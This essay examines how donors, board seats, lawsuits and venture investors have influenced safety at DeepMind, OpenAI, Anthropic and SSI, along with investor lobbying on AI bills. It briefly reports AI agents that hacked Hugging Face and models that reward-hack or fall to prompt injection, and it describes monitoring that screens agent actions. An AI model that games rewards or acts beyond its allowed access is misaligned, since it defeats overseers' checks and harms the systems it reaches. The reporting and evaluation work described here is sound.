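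Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google merged DeepMind and Brain in April 2023 to catch up with its rivals. The merger also made the scope of the military term unclear. Because a single unit now built all of Google's main models, a ban on military use of technology "coming out of DeepMind" could cover nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on how the lawyers had drafted it.

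The ban formally outlasted everything else in the deal. In 2018 DeepMind publicly pledged not to help build lethal autonomous weapons, and Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for some surveillance. Google dropped both exclusions in February 2025, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026 it signed a Pentagon contract that reportedly restricts the military even less than OpenAI's does, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, had sent Hassabis a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner. Turner resigned over the deal and writes as a critic, but much of what he describes is public.

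It is unknown whether the Pentagon contract breaches the 2014 agreement. The people who sold DeepMind would be best placed to object, but a safety term is much weaker when the person who would enforce it works for the company it binds. Hassabis was by then a senior Google executive and had announced the new principles himself.

In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist but remains DeepMind's chair, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. That month Google also moved DeepMind's 90-person responsibility team into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team would lose independence and access.

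### A billion dollars, mostly unpaid

OpenAI's founders wanted to avoid this kind of dependence, so they set up a nonprofit. In November 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, emailed Musk a plan for a board of five. He proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and that researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. Musk replied that the structure didn't seem optimal, and that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

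OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in commitments in December 2015. OpenAI (2024) said the figure was Musk's idea. He had offered by email to cover whatever the other donors did not provide. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, together roughly 13% of the amount announced. Tax filings show that YC Research, one of the named donors, gave nothing. Musk used to say he had given about $100 million, but the figure at trial was $38 million.

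OpenAI's donors had made their pledges in a blog post and could stop paying when they liked. Musk suspended his quarterly gifts in 2017. Altman testified that this left OpenAI with very little cash, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the trial. In 2018 OpenAI tried to raise $100 million and got just under $50 million, from donors including Hoffman's foundation, Amazon's cloud business, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

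Musk had leverage over OpenAI in 2017, probably more than any donor to a frontier lab has had since. How he used it is fairly well documented, though mainly by his opponents.

### Musk's bid for control

The argument began with the cost of chips. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, for about $12 million up front and $5–6 million in running costs over the following year. He expected hardware costs to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of the year and then become a for-profit research and hardware company. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting that month, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer.

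According to OpenAI's timeline, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the post of chief executive in autumn 2017. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, wrote on 4 September that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. On 15 September Musk registered a public benefit corporation to serve as the new OpenAI. Sutskever and Brockman then told him that the structure could leave him with absolute control over AGI, and that they had founded OpenAI to prevent that. Musk answered that they could start something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, and that he would give no more money until they committed to stay. In January 2018 he said OpenAI would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla. He resigned as co-chair the next month.

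OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, but the emails are his own words, and some help him. Notes of a call that September, in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out*, show him looking for a way to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that would still be "essentially philanthropic". He also worried about losing the moral high ground, which could reflect concern for the mission or for appearances.

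Safety hardly comes up in the exchanges about money. Musk's fear of AI is well documented, and by February 2016 he was warning his colleagues that DeepMind, in which he had invested, grew more likely every year to build a thinking machine. In response, he called for a "high sense of urgency" and an impressive result within six to nine months. A donor who fears AI can still push a lab to go faster if he also fears that somebody else will build it first.

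### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away Moskovitz's money, approached OpenAI much more deliberately. In March 2017 it recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director.

OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy instead offered general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and took a board seat. In *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy explains that it made the grant more for the partnership than for the work the money would fund. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect, and it reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the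 risks. Because it found planning ten years ahead very hard, it preferred staying close to an important lab, where it could react to events, over betting on one line of research.

The plan was for Karnofsky to visit OpenAI about once a week and use his board seat to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), study of future policy problems, and good basic research. The grant page mentions no conditions on OpenAI's legal form or the pace of its work.

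Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff reviewed the page with this disclosure before publication. Open Philanthropy saw the personal ties as helpful for communication, and they probably were, but they would also have made it harder for the people judging the grant to conclude that the partnership was a mistake.

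Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that $30 million from Open Philanthropy meant little to an organisation with $1 billion in pledges, so OpenAI must have wanted the approval of a respected funder worried about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. His inference was reasonable given the public figures, but donors actually paid only about $135 million. The grant equalled more than a fifth of that, and it began to arrive in the year Musk stopped giving. Open Philanthropy may therefore have had more bargaining power than either Hoffman or its own staff realised. It wrote on its website that it was comfortable with the size of its share because OpenAI had significant other revenue.

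Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether its partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat, produced "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter with apparent inside knowledge writes that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The same thread suggests that Altman had offered the seat casually, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. The commenter adds that it is very difficult to show what any one director changed. That is fair, but it means that even the best available defence of the $30 million grant can't cite a specific decision that the seat changed.

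OpenAI's largest decision of those years favored larger funders. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI created an arm that could pay investors a capped profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, over thirty times Open Philanthropy's entire grant. Karnofsky may well have thought the change was right, since OpenAI couldn't buy the chips it wanted with donations. At the end of 2020, Amodei left to found Anthropic with his sister, Karnofsky's wife, and Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. The grant's influence may have extended beyond the board seat, through the people it brought close to OpenAI, though nobody can trace that effect with confidence.

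### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk had no board seat after 2018, so he challenged OpenAI in court. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed in federal court on 5 August. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use them for the purpose he gave them for, and that Altman and Brockman had breached that trust and enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. He accused Microsoft of helping them. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, Altman and Brockman removed, and the 2025 restructuring undone. Other reports put the sum at $150 billion.

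Donors' lawsuits rarely get this far in the United States, because a state's attorney general normally polices charities and a donor who has made an unconditional gift usually has no further claim to it. Musk needed to show that his gift came with a condition, and his evidence was mostly emails and conversations from OpenAI's early years. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he had never made his gift conditional on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit, and that he had pushed for a for-profit company himself. Two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, and at least one said it had created value on the order of $200 billion for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

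The jury never reached that dispute because nine jurors unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. They had deliberated for less than two hours after a three-week trial. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The trust claim therefore failed if he knew of the conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before the federal filing. Musk said that he had understood the full change only in 2023. Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* that the jurors didn't believe him. It probably hurt his case that Zilis, who later sat on OpenAI's board and is the mother of four of his children, had kept him informed about OpenAI after he left.

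The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once. It did not settle whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether Microsoft had helped breach one, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* lists the last two among the questions the jury did not reach. Musk lost on timing, as he said, so OpenAI's lawyers were wrong to present the result as proof that the company had stuck to its mission.

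Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested he would struggle, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), because when he learned something is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact. In July, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reported an appeal in a different case, which xAI had brought over trade secrets. As far as the public record shows, Musk had not yet filed an appeal in the case over the charity.

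The time limit for suing is a serious problem for any donor who wants to hold a lab to its purpose. OpenAI changed in steps, and its leaders could defend each one as serving the mission. A donor who sued over the capped-profit arm in 2019 would have looked petty and had little harm to show. By 2023 the harm was easier to argue, but the time limit had probably passed. A signed agreement that named the forbidden steps, and required OpenAI to return the money if it took one, would have given Musk a much better case, though he would still have recovered only tens of millions of dollars from a company worth $852 billion.

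### How long each kind of influence lasted

| Influence | Form | Began | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn at DeepMind | Board seat | Early 2010s | Sale to Google, 2014 |
| DeepMind's ethics board | Term of the sale | 2014 | Google executives dominated reviews by 2021 |
| DeepMind's military ban | Term of the sale | 2014 | New principles in 2025, Pentagon contract in 2026 |
| Musk at OpenAI | Co-chair and donor | 2015 | Failed bid for control, 2018 |
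| Open Philanthropy at OpenAI | Board seat with a grant | 2017 | Microsoft's money from 2019; Karnofsky left in 2021 |
| Musk v. OpenAI | Lawsuit | 2024 | Dismissed as too late, 2026 |

The military ban lasted longest, which probably does show that backers should get things in writing. But Google also gave up little by keeping the ban while DeepMind was working on Go and protein folding. The ethics board, which came from the same sale, faded first. It might have got in Google's way much sooner, since a working board could have objected to almost any project. A specific ban is also easier to check than a promise of oversight, and staff like Turner could at least quote it to management.

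Board seats gave Tallinn and Karnofsky information and a chance to be heard while the labs still needed backers like them. Neither appears to have had a veto. Informal influence depended even more on continued funding, and when Musk withheld further money, OpenAI looked for richer investors.

Musk had his largest effect on the field by leaving labs where he had lost influence, or never had much, and starting competitors. After investing in DeepMind, he helped found OpenAI, and after losing the fight over OpenAI, he founded xAI. He added both labs to the race despite saying that he feared AI.

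## The commercial case for safety

The venture firms that later financed the labs mostly did not try to steer them towards safety. They argued that safety pays for itself because a careful lab wins more customers. On that view, an investor who wants a return and one who fears the technology should back the same company, and the risk of losing sales would keep a lab careful even without pressure from worried shareholders.

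### From safety research to a higher valuation

Much of what labs call safety research involves training models to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to trick them. Anthropic's best-known method, constitutional AI, gives the model a written list of principles and has it judge its own answers against them, whereas the older method relied on people to rate the answers. The commercial argument is that if this research works, the model behaves more consistently and a company can direct it more easily. A bank or hospital that fears an illegal or embarrassing answer would then choose that model over a rival's. The lab's revenue would grow, and so would its valuation, because investors tend to value a fast-growing company at a multiple of its revenue.

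The last step is easy to check for Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion in October 2026. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its listing in November 2026. Investors therefore paid roughly $61 for each dollar of annualised revenue in early 2025 and less than $19 at the listing, so sales growth accounts for the whole rise in valuation. These figures show no sign of a growing premium for safety, though they don't rule out a premium, because investors usually pay less per dollar of revenue as a company matures.

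A safety position can also help a lab recruit. In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its team for controlling superintelligent AI. Jan Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety and moved to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever founded SSI. The venture firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) reports that the company's mission made it easier to keep staff while Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic's shares were also rising very fast, which gave staff a financial reason to stay.

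Researchers are harder to impress than customers because they see the lab's work every day. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". If more of his colleagues came to agree, the lab's safety position would start to drive away the researchers it had attracted.

### What the venture firms wrote, and when

Lightspeed made the fullest version of the argument in *AI Safety vs AI Scalability is a False Dichotomy*, published on 27 October 2025, seven months after the firm led a $3.5 billion round in Anthropic. "Capabilities get you in the room. Reliability will get you the contract," it wrote, and it predicted that labs without safety would produce impressive demonstrations that large companies never used.

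Lightspeed compared AI safety to computer security. It had invested in Rubrik, a data-backup company that built security into its product early. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, customers wanted that protection, and Rubrik's revenue eventually passed $1 billion. The comparison works for AI failures that harm the customer. A company that loses its data bears the loss, so it will pay to prevent it, and the same is true of a company whose AI system corrupts its accounts. But if a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the lab's customers. Lightspeed also owned shares in Goodfire, Virtue AI and Cyera, which sell tools for inspecting, monitoring or defending against AI, so it stood to gain if buyers became more worried about these risks.

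Safety played a smaller part in the case that partners at Bessemer Venture Partners made for Anthropic. In *Why we backed Anthropic*, published in October 2024 after they had invested, Dholakia, Deeter and colleagues wrote mainly about the size of the market and Anthropic's access to customers through Amazon's and Google's clouds. They said safety was central to the company's mission, but one of the features they singled out for customers, that Anthropic never trained its models on clients' data, concerns privacy rather than safety.

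Bessemer invested in Anthropic again in March 2025 and gave four reasons in *$3.5 billion more for Anthropic*, by Dholakia, Deeter and colleagues. Safety came third, after demand from businesses and Anthropic's lead in coding. The partners called safety a "crucial competitive advantage" and praised the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous. They said competitors struggled to match it.

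Salesforce Ventures, which invested in Anthropic's 2023 round, is the only one of these firms to describe in detail what it thought before investing. According to its *Behind the Investment* (2026), it tested constitutional AI with technology chiefs at large companies and with Salesforce's own product teams, and concluded that the method was "a key selling point". This account is weaker evidence than one published in 2023 would have been, because the firm wrote it in February 2026, after the investment had succeeded, and Salesforce also uses Claude in its products.

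Spark Capital said less, though the firm's Yasmin Razavi praised Anthropic's dedication to safe and capable systems when the company announced its May 2023 funding round, which Spark led. Menlo Ventures has made its case largely through surveys of corporate buyers.

The firms made all of these statements after deciding to invest, and all of them would profit if customers and later investors believed the statements. Newcomer reported that before 2023, venture firms saw Anthropic's concern for safety as a drawback.

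| Firm | Known entry or lead role | Statement on safety | Sum invested | Stake at the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark Capital | Led round, May 2023 | May 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Salesforce Ventures | Joined round, 2023 | Feb 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Menlo Ventures | Led round, 2023–24 | Buyer surveys, 2024 and 2025 | Over $1bn | Nearly 1.5%, over $20bn |
| Bessemer | By Oct 2024 | Oct 2024, Mar 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
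| Lightspeed | Led round, Mar 2025 | Oct 2025 | Over $3bn | Over 2%, about $30bn |
| Iconiq | Led round, Sep 2025 | None prominent | $6.1bn | Second-largest financial investor |
| Sequoia | Joined round, early 2026 | None prominent | $3bn | Undisclosed |

The Straits Times reported the sums and stakes, and Lightspeed's $30 billion is 2% of the listing valuation. Menlo had made about twenty times its money and Lightspeed about ten times.

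### Whether buyers pay for it

The best figure in favour of the argument comes from a survey of 600 American technology buyers that Menlo published in November 2024. In it, 46% cited security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, while 44% cited price, 42% performance and 41% new capabilities. But a manager who feared a leak of customer records would have given the same answer as one who feared that AI might escape human control. The gaps between the four figures are also small for a survey of this size.

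Menlo put more weight on performance in its 2025 surveys. In July it estimated that Anthropic had about a third of the corporate market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%, and it credited much of Anthropic's rise to coding. Kahn reports that OpenAI disputes these numbers and points to its more than one million business customers. Anthropic claimed over 300,000. Figures the two companies gave their own investors that summer support Menlo on sales to software developers, where Anthropic had $3.1 billion of revenue and OpenAI $2.9 billion, but they don't show why customers chose Claude.

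The other well-known surveys of this market come from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and SSI. A survey from someone without shares in a lab would help, and an experiment would help more. A researcher could offer corporate buyers pairs of models that differed only in price and strength of safety evidence, then estimate how much more they would pay for stronger evidence. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment for frontier models.

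The evidence from customers is mixed. Nick Johnston of Salesforce told Kahn that clients in finance and health care had pushed his company to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. In an Anthropic sales sheet, an executive at the banking-software company nCino says trust and security policy was among the first things his team asked about, and that Anthropic seemed ahead. In the next sentence, he praises the model's performance. Anthropic chose these testimonials, but they suggest that some regulated firms screen suppliers on trust and security.

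The same sheet advertises both research on models that hide their intentions and, for customers, "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". A buyer could care only about these business benefits and still become a customer.

Other companies told Kahn they chose Claude for its performance, and none mentioned AI risk. Figma used Claude for a tool that builds working apps because Claude wrote better code, and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. IBM liked how well Claude handled old programming languages. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some Office features to Claude because it was better at spreadsheets and presentations. The drug company Novo Nordisk tried several models and built a system around Claude that cut the time to compile clinical trial reports from at least twelve weeks to about ten minutes.

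Lightspeed counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as proof of its argument. The tool reached annualised revenue of $500 million in about three months, which Lightspeed attributes to companies trusting it not to corrupt their code. But programmers who say they trust a coding tool mostly mean that its code works. Even Salesforce Ventures, which had called constitutional AI a selling point, wrote that Claude Code is now often what first brings customers to Anthropic.

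The two explanations overlap on reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers want to know whether the model does what they asked, and research on following instructions helps with that. So some safety research probably won customers by making the product better. It is much less clear that anybody paid extra for work on catastrophic risks. Consumers may behave a little differently, since downloads of Claude surged during Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

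One way to separate the explanations would be to see whether customers stayed when Claude was no longer the best at coding. OpenAI and Google overtook it on some coding tests in November 2025, but Anthropic led most rankings again within weeks, far too soon for large companies to have changed suppliers. Claude also cost considerably more than its rivals. Kahn thought companies were paying for small gains in accuracy and might stop as the gap between models narrowed.

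### What the advantage is worth, and for how long

In a hypothetical example, a lab bids for $100 million of contracts a year, $30 million of which comes from buyers who demand safety evidence such as test results and audits. If the lab replaces weak evidence with strong evidence, its share of that $30 million rises from 50% to 80%. This adds $9 million in revenue, or $4.5 million in profit at a 50% margin.

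If the research behind the evidence costs less than $4.5 million a year, it pays for itself. The commercial case gets stronger as the lab grows, because research doesn't have to grow as fast as sales. A lab that bid for $80 billion of contracts in the same proportions would gain $3.6 billion a year.

Now suppose a rival produces equally good evidence. The lab's win rate drops back to 50% and the $4.5 million gain disappears, but the research still costs as much as before. The lab can't easily stop paying for it, because if only the rival had the evidence, the lab might win just 20% of these contracts, and its profit on them would fall from $7.5 million to $3 million. The research is still worth doing, but it no longer earns the lab anything extra, so an investor should value the advantage only for the years before rivals catch up.

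Rivals have caught up with Anthropic on some of the safety measures that buyers can check. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of 17 safety tests that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One test covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, and two of Anthropic's recent models did it 4.1% of the time. Another test covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind.

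Anthropic does better in the tracker when compared with cheap open models that companies can run themselves. Prompt injection succeeded against Nvidia's open Nemotron model 94.3% of the time. A safety advantage over models like that could be worth a lot, because these are the competitors that could force Anthropic to lower its prices.

Anthropic's leaders say they want rivals to copy them. In what they call a "race to the top," a lab shows that it can adopt a safety practice and still succeed commercially, and competitors follow to avoid looking careless. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI released a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so the following May. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. By December OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this, according to thezvi's *AI #197*.

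Governments can speed up labs' copying of each other's safety practices. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Once every lab has an auditor, having one no longer gives customers a reason to choose Anthropic over its competitors.

Anthropic's mission conflicts with its investors' interests. If rivals copy its approach to safety, the industry becomes safer, but the investors lose an advantage they may have paid for. Lightspeed praised Anthropic for sharing its safety research with the industry, then described safety as the way to win premium contracts. It did not explain how the premium would last if rivals adopted the same practices.

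A safety advantage could last longer against small labs that can't afford the same tests and audits. PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes said the largest labs might keep out smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest choice, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees Anthropic's whole safety narrative as a way to strengthen its market position, and some critics add that the company wants regulation for the same purpose. If they are right, Anthropic's investors would keep more of the benefit, but only because rivals would find it harder to compete.

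### Safety work without a customer

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by type of safety research. To judge which types companies have a selfish reason to pursue, it considers whether each would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its models more useful.

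Better ways of using human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers. This research began as safety work but turned out to make chatbots more helpful, so any lab that wants customers has a reason to do it. Another 24% were on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model and could help a company that has to justify automated decisions to a regulator. A further 13% were on making models robust to strange or hostile inputs, and 11% were on testing for dangerous capabilities.

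Some areas of safety research had almost no papers and, according to the study, little prospect of stronger incentives. These included safety by design (such as formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways), risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other, and experiments that deliberately create a deceptive model to see whether safety techniques work on it. The count leaves out anything the companies kept private, and it is now more than two years old.

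Some of these incentives have since changed. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling a model that might be working against its developer. By August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at once on its main internal platform, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Anthropic screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. It now needs this kind of control to protect its own systems, whether or not customers ask for it. Anthropic also uses experiments with deceptive models in its sales sheet.

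The commercial case is weaker for pausing, because a lab that stops training a model that looks too dangerous loses sales to its rivals, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. Bessemer had praised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a competitive advantage, but in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote it and dropped the promise to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. Three months later investors valued the company at $965 billion. Revenue was growing so quickly that the valuation doesn't prove investors were indifferent to the change, but they evidently didn't think it would cost the company much.

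According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or removed commitments to pause. Some labs said their decision would depend on what competitors did. Here competition weakened safety commitments instead of strengthening them, because a lab that keeps such a promise while its rivals drop theirs bears the full disadvantage alone.

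### What Anthropic spends, and how outsiders grade it

Anthropic's prospectus gives much less support to the commercial case than its investors do. Hindustan Times reports that the company called safety work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and warned that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The company gave no figure for its spending on safety. A prospectus is written with lawsuits in mind, but it would still have been a good place for Anthropic to present any strong evidence that safety brings in revenue.

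It did publish a figure for computing power that month, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI systems themselves carried out, safety's share was about 12%, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reads the 12% differently, as the portion of all research computing that AI-run research used.)

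The 6% may understate Anthropic's safety effort, because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, and because some safety research needs many people but few chips. But the figure covers only one week, which Anthropic chose and measured itself. The share might be quite different in a later week, since this one ran from 13 to 20 July, just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other labs began to search their own systems for similar incidents.

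The 6% figure has few points of comparison. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the team that Sutskever and Leike led. It disbanded the team within a year, and press reports said the team never received its share. That promise covered several years and a different total, so 6% isn't necessarily worse than what OpenAI delivered. But 6% is a small share for a company that puts safety first in its announcements, even allowing for the cautious method.

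In July, the Future of Life Institute published the broadest outside comparison, its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. On the four-point US grading scale, they scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

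Anthropic therefore has some practice to support its safety position, and the reviewers ranked it first in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wider range of outside testers. No company scored above a C− for its plans to prevent the most extreme dangers, the part of safety that customers have least reason to pay for. Large customers can reward a lab's safety position, but they can also weaken it. The reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work and noted that several labs had dropped earlier bans on military use and sought defence contracts.

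The institute has its own possible conflict of interest, because its co-founder Jaan Tallinn owns Anthropic shares. His stake probably isn't why Anthropic ranked first, since the experts assigned the grades independently and several of them are harsh critics of every lab. Still, the ranking would be easier to rely on if somebody without that connection had produced it.

Investors don't seem to require good safety grades before funding a lab. xAI raised $20 billion in early 2026, a few months before the institute gave its safety programme an F. Reviewers could find no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

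### A lab with nothing to sell

SSI had a safety position but no product, so the argument that safety wins customers can't explain why investors funded it. When Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company in June 2024, they said its business model would keep safety "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised about $2 billion in spring 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. (Other reports say $32 billion.) Little is public about the terms of the deal beyond the price. At the time, SSI had about 20 employees and a website with little more than a 223-word mission statement. It had said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence.

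According to the Journal, investors backed SSI mainly because of Sutskever. He had helped develop the technology behind ChatGPT, and he told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the methods used at OpenAI. James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, which had not invested, called an investment in SSI "super-high risk" with a chance of backing someone who would change the world. A less famous team with the same commitment to safety would surely not have raised that money. SSI presented itself to the public entirely in terms of safety, but its investors were probably betting on a scientific breakthrough.

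By August 2026 SSI had raised $7 billion in all, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). It had more than 50 employees, and one of its founders, Daniel Gross, had left for Meta. Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* suspects that much of the $5 billion from Nvidia will return to Nvidia as payment for chips. (The reported rounds add up to about $8 billion, so at least one of these figures is off.)

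According to the same article, several investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, but it doesn't identify those who complained or specify what they asked for. One investor, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, said SSI planned to release its first language model by the end of that month. Sutskever had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually. So investors may have pushed him towards a release, or he may have been moving that way already.

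Outside experts quoted by Globes expected SSI's model to keep learning after release by updating itself as it read. Some thought this would also make it safer, but others doubted that SSI had solved the safety problem. A model that keeps changing is harder to check in advance because the version customers use next month is not the one the lab tested.

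## Investors and the politics of AI regulation

Customers pay for only some kinds of safety work, but a law can require every lab to do the rest. Such a law changes a careful lab's value relative to its rivals, so investors have a financial reason to support or oppose AI bills, however dangerous they think AI is.

### How a safety rule moves money between labs

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise too. Suppose a law requires testing and security work that costs any frontier lab $50 million a year. Lab A already spends $45 million on this work, so it must spend $5 million more. Lab B spends $10 million, so it must spend $40 million more. If B then delays a product and loses customers worth $50 million in annual profit to A, A ends up $45 million a year better off and B $90 million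 a year worse off.

An investor who owns 5% of A gains $2.25 million a year from the law, and one who owns 5% of B loses $4.5 million. An investor who owns 5% of both loses $2.25 million, because customers only move from one of its companies to the other, while both companies pay to comply. That investor might still want the law if it made a ruinous accident less likely.

If Congress forbids such laws, A will keep paying $45 million for work that B can mostly skip. Unless customers reward A for that work, its investors will eventually question the expense.

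A startup with $60 million in revenue could hardly survive a $50 million expense. Lawmakers therefore usually exempt small developers, and much of the argument about AI bills is over which developers count as small.

### Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, SSI, xAI, Mistral and many startups that build on other companies' models. xAI and Mistral both failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety grading, so a law requiring more safety work would probably cost them a lot. But the firm's founders also object to such laws on principle. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that slowing AI down would lead to deaths.

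In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz said the bill would hurt startups. Almost no startup trained models that expensive, but many used Meta's free open models, and Meta might have stopped releasing them if the law made it liable for what others did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

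In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million, as Fortune (2025) reported. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports a single national law that would regulate AI lightly and override state laws.

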